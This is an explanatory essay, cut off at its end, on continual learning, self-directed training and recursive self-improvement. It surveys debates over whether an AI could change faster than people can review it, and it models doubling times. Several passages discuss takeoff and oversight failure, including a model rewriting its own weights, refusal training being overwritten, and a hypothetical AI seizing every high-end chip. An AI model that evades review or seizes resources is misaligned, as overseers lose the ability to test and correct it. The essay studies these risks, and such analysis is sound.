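# Could AI Systems That Keep Learning Improve Themselves Faster Than Humans Can Oversee Them?

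## Frozen models, continual learning and self-directed training

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developer sets the weights by training the model, tests it and releases it as a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change. Researchers in continual learning want a model to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skill after release, without losing what it learned before. Some also want the model to direct its own training. If both efforts succeeded, a model could in principle help to build a better version of itself, which would then do the same, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The main safety concern is that people need time to test and correct a changed system, and they may not have enough if it keeps changing.

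### How training works

Training starts from a measure of error, the loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For each weight, one can calculate how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight a small step downhill:

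new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that fixes the size of the step.

A simple model has a single weight, which multiplies its input. If its one training example has input 2 and right answer 6, the weight should be 3. If the weight starts at 1, the model outputs 2, which is 4 too low, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × input × (output − right answer), or 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step brings the weight to 2.28 and a third to about 2.57, with later steps moving it closer to 3. A learning rate of 0.3 would be too high. The first step would move the weight to 5.8 and nearly double the loss, and every later step would land further from 3.

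In large models, the same arithmetic applies to billions of weights at once. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text. In post-training, they use smaller sets of examples and human ratings of the model's answers to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

A learning rule is a procedure that turns experience into weight changes. Gradient descent is one such rule, and others are possible. In a dissertation defence at Stanford, Yang (2026) summed up an AI system as a learning algorithm applied to a training signal. At present, people choose both the algorithm and the signal.

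### Why released models stay frozen

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that freezing the weights matters more than it seems to. Because the weights don't change, a government institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities is testing the same model that users will get. Companies do collect feedback and train new versions on it, but each version goes through the same steps again.

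No mechanical obstacle prevents a company from continuing to train a model after release. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that the process would be the same as post-training, with new user input continually run through the existing training pipeline. But if every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could erase parts of its original training, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's survey of the field. A day of use also yields very little usable training data, which the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* lists as a difficulty alongside forgetting.

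Cost is another reason to keep models frozen, at least when the alternative is giving each user a private copy that keeps changing. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimated that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 requests share the same weights at once. By that rough calculation, running a separate set of weights for one person could use computing power more than a hundred times less efficiently.

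A frozen model can still adapt, because its output depends on the text it is given. Users can put instructions, examples or whole documents into a prompt, and some models accept a million tokens or more. Retrieval software can search a database or the web and add the results to the prompt. Products can also keep notes on earlier conversations and include them in later ones. None of this changes the weights, so it is easy to undo. If a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

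Yang's defence included a comparison that helps show how much a model loses when its weights are left unchanged. It used multiple-choice questions about 265 books and articles that a small model, Llama 3 8B, did not already know. The model answered 39.5% correctly without the texts and 60.4% when it could consult them. Yang and colleagues then trained it further on text that a language model had written about the same books and articles. After that, it answered 56.2% correctly from memory and 62.6% with the texts. For facts, then, looking things up worked slightly better than learning them, and doing both added only about two points over looking things up. Skills may be different, and much of the dispute described below depends on whether they are.

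### Four ways of learning that people often confuse

In online learning, a system updates after each new example or small batch, while it is in use. For example, the algorithms behind social-media feeds adjust to a user's interests in real time, without a separate round of training and testing.

Continual learning means that a system gains something lasting from a stream of new experience and keeps what it had already learned, whether the updates come every second or every month. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers taught one small model, Qwen3-8B, three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. After each stage, they tested it on all three. The researchers picked the examples, ran the updates and chose which version to carry forward, so people controlled the process throughout.

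In active learning, the system chooses which examples to learn from, within a pool that people supply. For example, a hospital might want software to spot tumours but be able to pay radiologists to label only a thousand scans. The software picks the scans on which its predictions are least certain, the radiologists label them, and engineers retrain the software.

Self-directed training goes further by letting the system decide what to learn, from which data, and when or how its weights change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) describes a partial example. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its marked answers to practice mathematics problems, and a limited number of chances to run itself. They blocked gradient descent, so the model had to produce any change through its own reasoning and code.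 In one set of eight sessions, it submitted an edit in three and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The gain is real but narrow. Many of the original failures were answers that ran on until they hit the length limit (in one case the model repeated the same sentence 549 times), and the task asked for an edit that would reduce such failures. The result therefore looks more like a repair than new knowledge. The edits also didn't build on one another, because every session started from the original weights. Smaller models in the same family did worse, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

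The four examples differ in what they leave to people:

| Example | Who picks the data | Who controls the update | Who decides what goes into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning: a social-media feed | Users, through their behaviour | Engineers write the rule, which then runs unattended | Nobody, for any single update |
| Continual learning: three subjects in turn | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
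| Active learning: tumour scans | The system, from a pool people supply | Engineers | The hospital |
| Self-directed training: a model editing its weights | The model, from a pool people supply | The model, within limits people set | The model, after a test people built |

These arrangements can occur separately or together. Yang's definition of a "continually self-improving AI" combines several of them. The system must keep taking knowledge into its weights without catastrophic forgetting, generate training material that improves it beyond what human material can, and design its own learning algorithm. A company could achieve the first without the other two, and its model would then change constantly but in directions people chose.

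### Catastrophic forgetting

Forgetting is the main technical obstacle to continual learning. When a network trains on new material, it can lose earlier abilities suddenly and almost completely. Researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago and still see it in large language models.

The one-weight model shows why. It has learned to turn 2 into 6, with a weight of 3. Suppose it is then trained on a second task, in which the right answer for the same input is −2. Gradient descent moves the weight to −1. The loss on the new task falls to zero, but the loss on the old one rises from zero to 64, because the gradient is now computed only from the new task. Training on both examples equally would bring the weight to 1, with a loss of 16 on each. No single weight can fit both tasks, but a network with billions of weights often can, provided that the old task still influences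 training.

The simplest remedy is therefore to mix in old data. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones on top, so the original knowledge stays intact. Transformer compares the additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

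Other researchers divide the network into fast and slow parts, loosely modeled on the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes gradually. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning work extends the idea to several speeds of learning. In the most recent version, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), the model takes in temporary information quickly during a "wake" phase and consolidates it during a "sleep" phase.

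Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to a cure. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an investor's podcast about the company they founded to build agents that keep learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less.

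The three-subject experiment suggests that the remedies have drawbacks. One method rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. Its score on the finance questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back once it moved on to biology, so a frozen model with an evolving prompt can forget too. A method that trained the weights while keeping the model close to its own previous answers was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But in a second experiment, on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, similarly conservative methods had difficulty replacing outdated information. Reinforcement learning handled these changes better but was sensitive to noise in the reward. These results come from one small model, but the conflict between keeping old knowledge and revising it probably affects other models too.

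Forgetting could also make a model less safe. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns aggressively from its users might gradually overwrite that tendency.

### Is continual learning a missing ability?

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for a podcast, and rated their work five out of ten. A human assistant who starts at that level improves over six months of feedback, but the models did not. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added that AI companies were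 training models in individual skills, such as using a web browser or Excel, and that this approach would be doomed if a human-like learner were close.

Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might prove easier than it looks, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. When Patel pressed him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said there was a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two, but he also doubted that a solution was needed. He argued that two things might together be enough: pretraining gives models broader knowledge than any person has, and a prompt of a million tokens holds what a human would take days or weeks to read. As evidence, he cited programming, where engineers rarely complain that the model is new to the company, because it can read the code.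 Patel replied that programming is a special case because a codebase is a written record of the job, and most jobs have nothing like it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, took a third position in the newsletter Interconnects, arguing that models will never learn as people do and do not need to. In Lambert's view, almost nobody has yet given a model all the relevant documents and history of their job in a form it can read. Lambert expected that by about 2027 products would do this with stronger models, and that the result would look like continual learning even though the models' weights never change.

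Much of the disagreement is about what an employee learns in those six months. If it is mostly information, a long enough prompt can supply it, as Yang's comparison of reading with training suggests. If it is mostly skill, notes may not be enough. Patel later illustrated this with a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each reads the written notes of the one before, but no set of notes will let the next student play well at the first attempt. The three-subject study gives this some support, because prompt-based methods alone were insufficient in most of its settings. However, it used a model with 8 billion weights, which makes much poorer use of a long prompt than the leading models do. Patel is also asking what it would take to replace a whole employee, while Amodei is asking what it would take to transform the economy, which may well require less.

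A model with frozen weights and a growing store of notes still behaves differently after six months, even if the notes are easier to inspect and delete than changes to weights. Lambert's route is therefore not obviously safer for oversight.

### How things stand in December 2026

No leading AI company appears to have released a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that updates its own weights in use. In February 2026, the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* said that none had this ability, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explained that researchers had not made the technique robust enough to build in. Patel was still writing about it in the future tense in August. On 27 October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static", and in November Fan and colleagues took the frozen model as their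 starting point. Less than four weeks remain for Douglas's prediction to come true. Companies may be further along in their laboratories than in their products, and some makers of coding tools already retrain and replace their models often, though each replacement is frozen once it ships.

Continual learning still attracts effort and money. Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, aims to write a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that each customer has a model that is always training. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thought the world would probably have superintelligence by 2036, but named unsolved continual learning as one of the most likely technical reasons it might not.

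### Change time and review time

Let C be the time a system takes to change significantly, meaning enough that earlier test results no longer describe it. Let R be the time people need to test the changed system and act on what they find. Oversight can keep up if R is shorter than C, because each review finishes while its results still apply. If C is 10 days and R is 60, the system changes significantly six times during one review. Freezing the model removes the problem between releases, because C is then effectively infinite.

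Neither R nor C has an agreed value. One indication of R comes from a proposal by Anthropic. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company had asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. This is a proposed pause, not a measurement of how long testing takes. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections for a model that improves every day, which would allow one to three months of learning between inspections. Whether that is too long depends on how much the model can change in a month, and so on C. It remains to be settled whether continual learning, combined with self-directed training, could bring C below R, and whether people could then either speed up their reviews or hold the system still until they had finished.

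## The argument that a self-directed learner could outrun its overseers

The argument that a learning system could change faster than people can review it has five premises:

1. The system turns experience into lasting ability.
2. It chooses the experience that teaches it most.
3. As it becomes more able, it also becomes a better learner.
4. Copies of the system can pool what they learn.
5. People cannot review the changes as fast as they happen.

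If a system learns in this way, the time it takes to change significantly (C) keeps shrinking. If people can't shorten the time they need to test the system and respond (R), C eventually falls below R. The five premises come from writers spread over sixty years, most of whom were not thinking about continual learning, and some versions of the argument don't use all five.

### What continual learning supplies by itself

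Continual learning supports little of the argument beyond the premise that experience becomes lasting ability. A model could learn a little every working day from data that engineers select, using a learning rule that never changes. Its abilities might grow for years, but little would make the growth speed up, and its developer could stop it every month for a check.

A system can choose its own experience only if people give it control over its training data. Hospital software that picks which scans radiologists should label already has a little of this control. But picking the most useful scan from a pool is much easier for a system than working out that it needs to learn organic chemistry, finding good sources and noticing when they are wrong.

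A system might learn more easily as it becomes more capable simply because knowledge makes related knowledge easier to acquire, as knowing Spanish helps with learning Italian. A continual learner would get some of this benefit without any special design, but the benefit runs out once it has learned the related subjects. Growth that keeps accelerating probably requires the system to improve the learning process itself, for example by finding a better learning rule than gradient descent. People can't do this to themselves, because even when a student adopts better study habits, the student's neurons still change by the same biological rules.

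Digital learners differ most from human ones in their potential to pool what separate copies learn. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each spend a day on a different job. If they could combine everything they learned, the model would gain nearly three years of experience in one day, and about 164 years during a 60-day review. However, combining what the copies learned is harder than copying the model. One simple method is to average the copies' weights. But if one copy of the one-weight model has a weight of 3 and another, trained on the conflicting task, has a weight of −1, the average of 1 is wrong for both tasks, so pooling meets the same difficulty as catastrophic forgetting. The copies could instead pool their records and train one model on all of them, though this would take more compute.

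The premise about review concerns people as well as machines. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from how the system learns. People decide how often to freeze a system for testing, and they could use other AI systems to speed up the tests.

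### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The oldest part of the argument is that a system can use its abilities to gain further abilities. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since those activities include designing machines, it could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, making the first such machine the last invention people need ever make.

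Good's argument doesn't require continual learning. Each machine could remain unchanged after it was built, because the improvement happens from one machine to the next. The argument also doesn't establish how much better each machine would be. If the first improvement is worth 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, every machine is better than the one before it, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

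In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made that gap the central question. He asked about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to in the next round is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1.

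In Fermi's Chicago reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much it adds. Fermi could let the reaction grow and shut it down after 28 minutes because he had calculated the threshold beforehand. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands learning algorithms nearly as well, and he warned against taking the comparison as evidence that AI would behave like uranium.

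Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. A system that invests w units of work gains log(w), and if it reinvests that gain it reaches log(w + log(w)). With a million units and logarithms to base 10, reinvesting raises the total from 6 to about 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, although in the economist Robin Hanson's version world output still doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are far above the break-even point. Yudkowsky favoured this outcome, partly because humans evolved much greater intelligence without exponentially more evolutionary time, and partly because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or bigger brains. The evolutionary evidence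 is limited, since it comes from one lineage under natural selection, and Yudkowsky called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same question as a ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with a given amount of effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work.

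Suppose people supply 100 units of effort a year and recalcitrance is 10, so the system gains 10 points a year. After crossover, suppose the system supplies one unit of effort for each point of its own ability. It gains 10 points a year at 100 points, 20 at 200 and 40 at 400, so its ability doubles about every seven years. But if recalcitrance also rises, to 20 at 200 points and 40 at 400, the gain stays at 10 points a year and the feedback doesn't speed up improvement.

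Bostrom expected that once AI reached human level, the effort going into improving it would rise steeply, while the difficulty of improving it would stay level or fall. He concluded that the step to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, sets out the reasoning in ten steps and questions whether AI would soon reach crossover, the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than humans do. In the guide's example, Google makes web search 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, this saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback becomes significant only when a product does a large share of its makers' work.

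As the guide notes, the ratio is also true by definition. Any rate of progress fits it, because one can always choose a value of recalcitrance that produces that rate. To make a prediction, someone has to estimate recalcitrance independently.

### Byrnes's brain-like learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends the idea of "foom" in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). The word is slang for a very sudden rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks large language models (LLMs) will never lead to superintelligence, though most researchers who expect rapid progress think they will. He expects that someone will instead discover or copy the way the human brain learns.

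Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is made of about 100 million similar units. He says they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. People on the African savannah had the brain design that later produced farming, science and rockets, and nobody had to redesign it for each new task. It is therefore hard to dispute that a very powerful general learning algorithm exists and that AI researchers haven't found it. It is less clear that the algorithm is simple. Byrnes acknowledges that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

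Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like learner does anything impressive, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which he defines as figuring things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about LLMs, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes estimates that the gap will last 0 to 2 calendar years, where zero would mean that a single training run passes both points, perhaps in the same week. He expects this kind of AI to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". He presents all his figures as guesses.

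Byrnes explains why the gap could be so small by comparing LLMs with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. An LLM gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it becomes useful quickly, but Byrnes thinks this limits it to roughly what humans already know. AlphaZero had no human games to imitate and started from random play. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more, because its method didn't depend on human knowledge. Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to follow the same path. He thinks any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would already have kept it from becoming impressive.

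Critics object to the analogy on two grounds. The first is that Go is simple enough for a program to simulate perfectly, so AlphaZero could generate as much experience as it needed. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written about the brain's efficiency, points out that it trained on far more games than any human expert plays in a lifetime and learned no more from each game than a human does. A system learning chemistry or business can't generate reliable experience as easily. The second objection comes from a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player took 30 to 300 times as much compute, and notes that computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go if programs before AlphaZero are included. Some of those programs imitated humans and played quite well. The analogy therefore supports the claim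 that AI need not stop at human level, but not the claim that AI as a whole would pass it within weeks.

The scenario does not need recursive self-improvement, because a system that learns fast enough can outrun its reviewers even if its learning never speeds up. *AI 2027* also predicts a sharp takeoff, but it assumes that AI research is hard and getting harder, while the effort put into it grows even faster. Byrnes derives the takeoff from low recalcitrance alone, meaning that further progress takes little effort. He writes that self-improvement could still happen, but would only shorten the end of an already short period. His version of the argument therefore relies much less on greater ability speeding up learning than on lasting learning from self-chosen experience and the advantages a computer has over a brain, which he says include cloning and merging the clones' weight updates.

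A learner of this kind would also undermine testing. When evaluators test an AI for dangerous abilities, they find out only what it can do that day. As Byrnes puts it, the AI might fail to understand something during the test and then figure it out later. He imagines a superintelligence that can't answer a question about cryptocurrency because it has never come across the subject. It spends a day reading and experimenting, and comes back knowing more than an expert. In that case C is one day, at least for that subject. The point holds for much weaker learners too, and doesn't depend on the rest of the scenario. Evaluators could reduce the problem by giving the system a week to study before the test, but they would then know only what it can learn in a week.

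Byrnes doubts that anyone will release such a system before it becomes superintelligent. It would cost little to train, so its makers wouldn't need early revenue, and their engineers could spend their time improving it rather than preparing it for customers. If he is right, safety rules that apply when a company releases a model would take effect too late.

### Would weaker learners come first?

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden jump. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. Developers would have been using cloning, pooling and extra speed for years to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so these advantages would not all arrive at once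 when AI reached human level.

The objection challenges an unstated assumption that the premises all become true at about the same time, before people have had any practice with weaker systems. It doesn't dispute the premises about learning, but it makes the review premise less likely to hold, because people would have built tests and tools for slower learners before a very fast one arrived. But Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with a fast one. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. Christiano also puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the debate.

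One of Bostrom's examples has turned out as Christiano would expect. Bostrom suggested that a human-level machine could improve enormously by reading the whole internet. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* asked why the machine wouldn't have read it already, when it was less capable. LLM developers trained models on internet text when the models could barely hold a conversation.

Byrnes argues that slow progress would require a bottleneck that lets the new kind of AI do impressive things but keeps it from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of a plausible one. A critic can argue that developers would have used up any single ingredient earlier, but not that they would have used up all of them. If researchers got stuck, Byrnes says, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers that describe the brain's tricks in detail.

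The long comment suggests that early brain-like systems might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain to match top experts, and that closing that gap would take years of work on algorithms. During those years, companies would run the inefficient versions in large data centres, probably combined with LLMs, and everyone would see them coming. The commenter expects someone with a large cluster to have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

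This seems to me the more likely pattern on the record so far, but the record consists mostly of LLMs.

Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as learning from a prompt has since GPT-3, and to take another five to ten years to reach human level. Byrnes replied to this kind of evidence in a note added in July 2026. He argues that, to the extent LLM algorithms have improved through many small gains, those gains come from features such as heavy use of data and compute, which a brain-like learner wouldn't share.

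He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. But he argues that an answer can take a long time to find and still look simple in hindsight. His examples of simple ideas that came late include wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

### Shallow learning and deep skill

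Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on the forum LessWrong, questions how much continual learning would add to current models. Nesov thinks pretraining gives a model broad but shallow intelligence, while reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative skill in narrow areas such as competition mathematics. People still choose those areas and build the training exercises by hand. Continual learning might only adapt a model to a particular job at the shallow level. Such a model could be worth a great deal of money and displace many workers without being much more dangerous, and its economic effects might alert the public to what is coming.

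Nesov accepts that a model could retain what it learns from experience, but doubts that this would include the kind of ability that makes it a better learner. He thinks this limit would disappear if a model could apply reinforcement learning to itself, choosing new skills and setting up its own exercises. That would be self-directed training, so his position supports the distinction between a model that only keeps learning and one that also decides what to learn. His forecast covers roughly 2026 to 2028, and he expects more compute to make other methods possible after that.

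Byrnes is sceptical about continual learning in LLMs for a different reason. A model could think about a problem, write down its conclusion and train on it, but he expects some conclusions to be wrong. Training would store these errors in the weights, and the model would then build further errors on them. This is an objection to the first premise as it applies to LLMs, and it is strongest where nobody can check the conclusions. It is weaker in programming and mathematics, where a company can run the code or verify the proof before training the model on the result.

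### How soon a new kind of learner might appear

If LLMs can't supply the premises, it is tempting to conclude that the danger is far away. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that it might not be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last from how long it has lasted already. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a certain size, a common form of the rule gives the chance of waiting more than t further years as

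T ÷ (T + t)

The chance is one half when t equals T and three quarters when t is a third of T, so there is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within a third of T. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, appeared nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of something as important within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to sixteen years ago, which gives a 25% chance of something as important as deep learning within about five years.

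The rule uses no information about AI, and each estimate is based on a single interval, so the numbers are only a rough guide. They do show that needing a new paradigm doesn't have to mean waiting decades. Alexander thinks that the growing number of researchers, and help from AI itself, will probably make the wait shorter than these estimates.

Alexander does not deny any of the five premises, but he disagrees with Byrnes about what happens next. When an old method stops improving with scale, Alexander expects companies to spend a few months trying ideas they already have, after which progress will continue from where LLMs stopped, "going at the same rate". Byrnes expects a new algorithm to have its own relationship between compute and ability, which would make the old trend irrelevant. One of Alexander's observations supports Byrnes's view. It took five years to get from the transformer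 to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done so. A new algorithm could get enormous amounts of compute almost at once, so ability might jump instead of rising at the old rate.

### Does each improvement need a new training run?

Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues that training limits the speed of the self-improvement feedback loop. To improve itself, a system has to design a better network or learning algorithm and then train it, which takes compute and time however good the design is. He estimates that even an AI that seized every high-end AI chip in the world might need more than a week to train a successor one level above human.

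Better algorithms could reduce that cost, but Cannell doubts that anyone will suddenly find one that is many times more efficient. Evolution has tested designs for nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, and in his view it repeatedly arrived at the same general solution, which AI researchers have since rediscovered as neural networks. He thinks the brain is already close to the best that its materials allow. Commenters on the post asked why humans had then pulled so far ahead of other animals. Cannell answered that language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, a transition that he says happens only once.

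Cannell's position is more moderate than the title suggests. He calls a fast takeoff "possible but unlikely", and says he would take it more seriously given certain developments, including better methods for training across scattered computers and evidence that matching the brain takes less compute than he thinks. He also accepts that AI systems can keep absorbing knowledge indefinitely and run much faster than people, but he denies that a more able system quickly becomes a much better learner. This objection only partly applies to Byrnes's scenario, which doesn't depend on repeated redesign, but the two still disagree about compute. Byrnes expects training a human-level system to take a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022. With GPT-4 as the benchmark, Cannell's range is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

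Cannell's limit may apply even to a system that is always updating and never seems to start a new training run. In a reply beneath his post, Cannell says that the brain also learns through training runs, only shorter and more frequent ones, some of them during sleep. An AI that learned this way would still need to be trained, but in many small updates. That would change oversight significantly, even if the total amount of training stayed the same. People can test the result of a long training run when it ends, before anyone uses it, but a stream of small updates has no such point unless somebody imposes one.

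### Whether people could impose a pause

Byrnes accepts that developers could in principle go slowly. He thinks this would require one group with a large lead and excellent secrecy to use that lead for testing, and would gain months at best. He expects that if the algorithm leaked, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and governments couldn't watch them all. His pessimism depends heavily on his guess about how much compute a fast learner needs. If it needs a large data centre, as Cannell and the long comment's author expect, only a few companies could build such a learner, and a government could require them to freeze it at set intervals.

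Cannell hopes to test new systems in simulations before they reach the real world, much as governments now test nuclear weapons on computers. A simulation could run long enough for a system to learn, which would partly answer Byrnes's point about what it figures out later. But the simulation would have to contain whatever the system would later learn from, and the people running it would still need time to read the results.

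## Mathematical models of a system that improves its own learning

An economic model that Charles Jones published in 1995 makes Bostrom's recalcitrance measurable, at least in principle. It describes how technology can keep improving even though new ideas get harder to find, and most recent mathematical work on recursive self-improvement adapts it.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a fixed set of chips. Let L stand for research effort, such as the number of people improving the software. The model is

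growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers helps. In most versions of the model, λ is 1 or below because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team makes A grow 29% more slowly each time A doubles.

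The progress of a team of fixed size therefore gradually slows. With these two values, the team would have to grow by a factor of 1.78 each time A doubles to keep A growing at a steady rate. The ratio r = λ/β, here 1.2, expresses this relationship as a return on research, which is roughly the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays the same. When A doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

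growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the research team at no extra cost. If a steady pace requires only 1.78 times the team, the surplus speeds up progress. If β is 0.75, which makes r 0.8, a steady pace requires 2.38 times the team, so doubling it isn't enough and progress slows down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1.

The table works this out for λ = 0.6, assuming that the first doubling takes six months.

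| | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, as a multiple of the last | 0.93 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |

The cases are hard to tell apart at first. With r at 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.6 months instead of 6, a difference an observer could easily put down to chance. But the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into about seven and a half years. At that point A becomes infinite in the model, which mathematicians call a singularity. In reality, something would stop the process earlier, so the singularity is best read as a sign that the equation no longer applies.

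An r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r at 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If a doubling counts as a significant change and a review takes 60 days, reviewers would fall behind for the first four months and could then start to catch up. With r at 3, they would never catch up, because the doublings shrink to 19 days, then 12, then 7.6. (These examples ignore duplicated work, so the pace changes faster than in the table.)

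### Estimates of r

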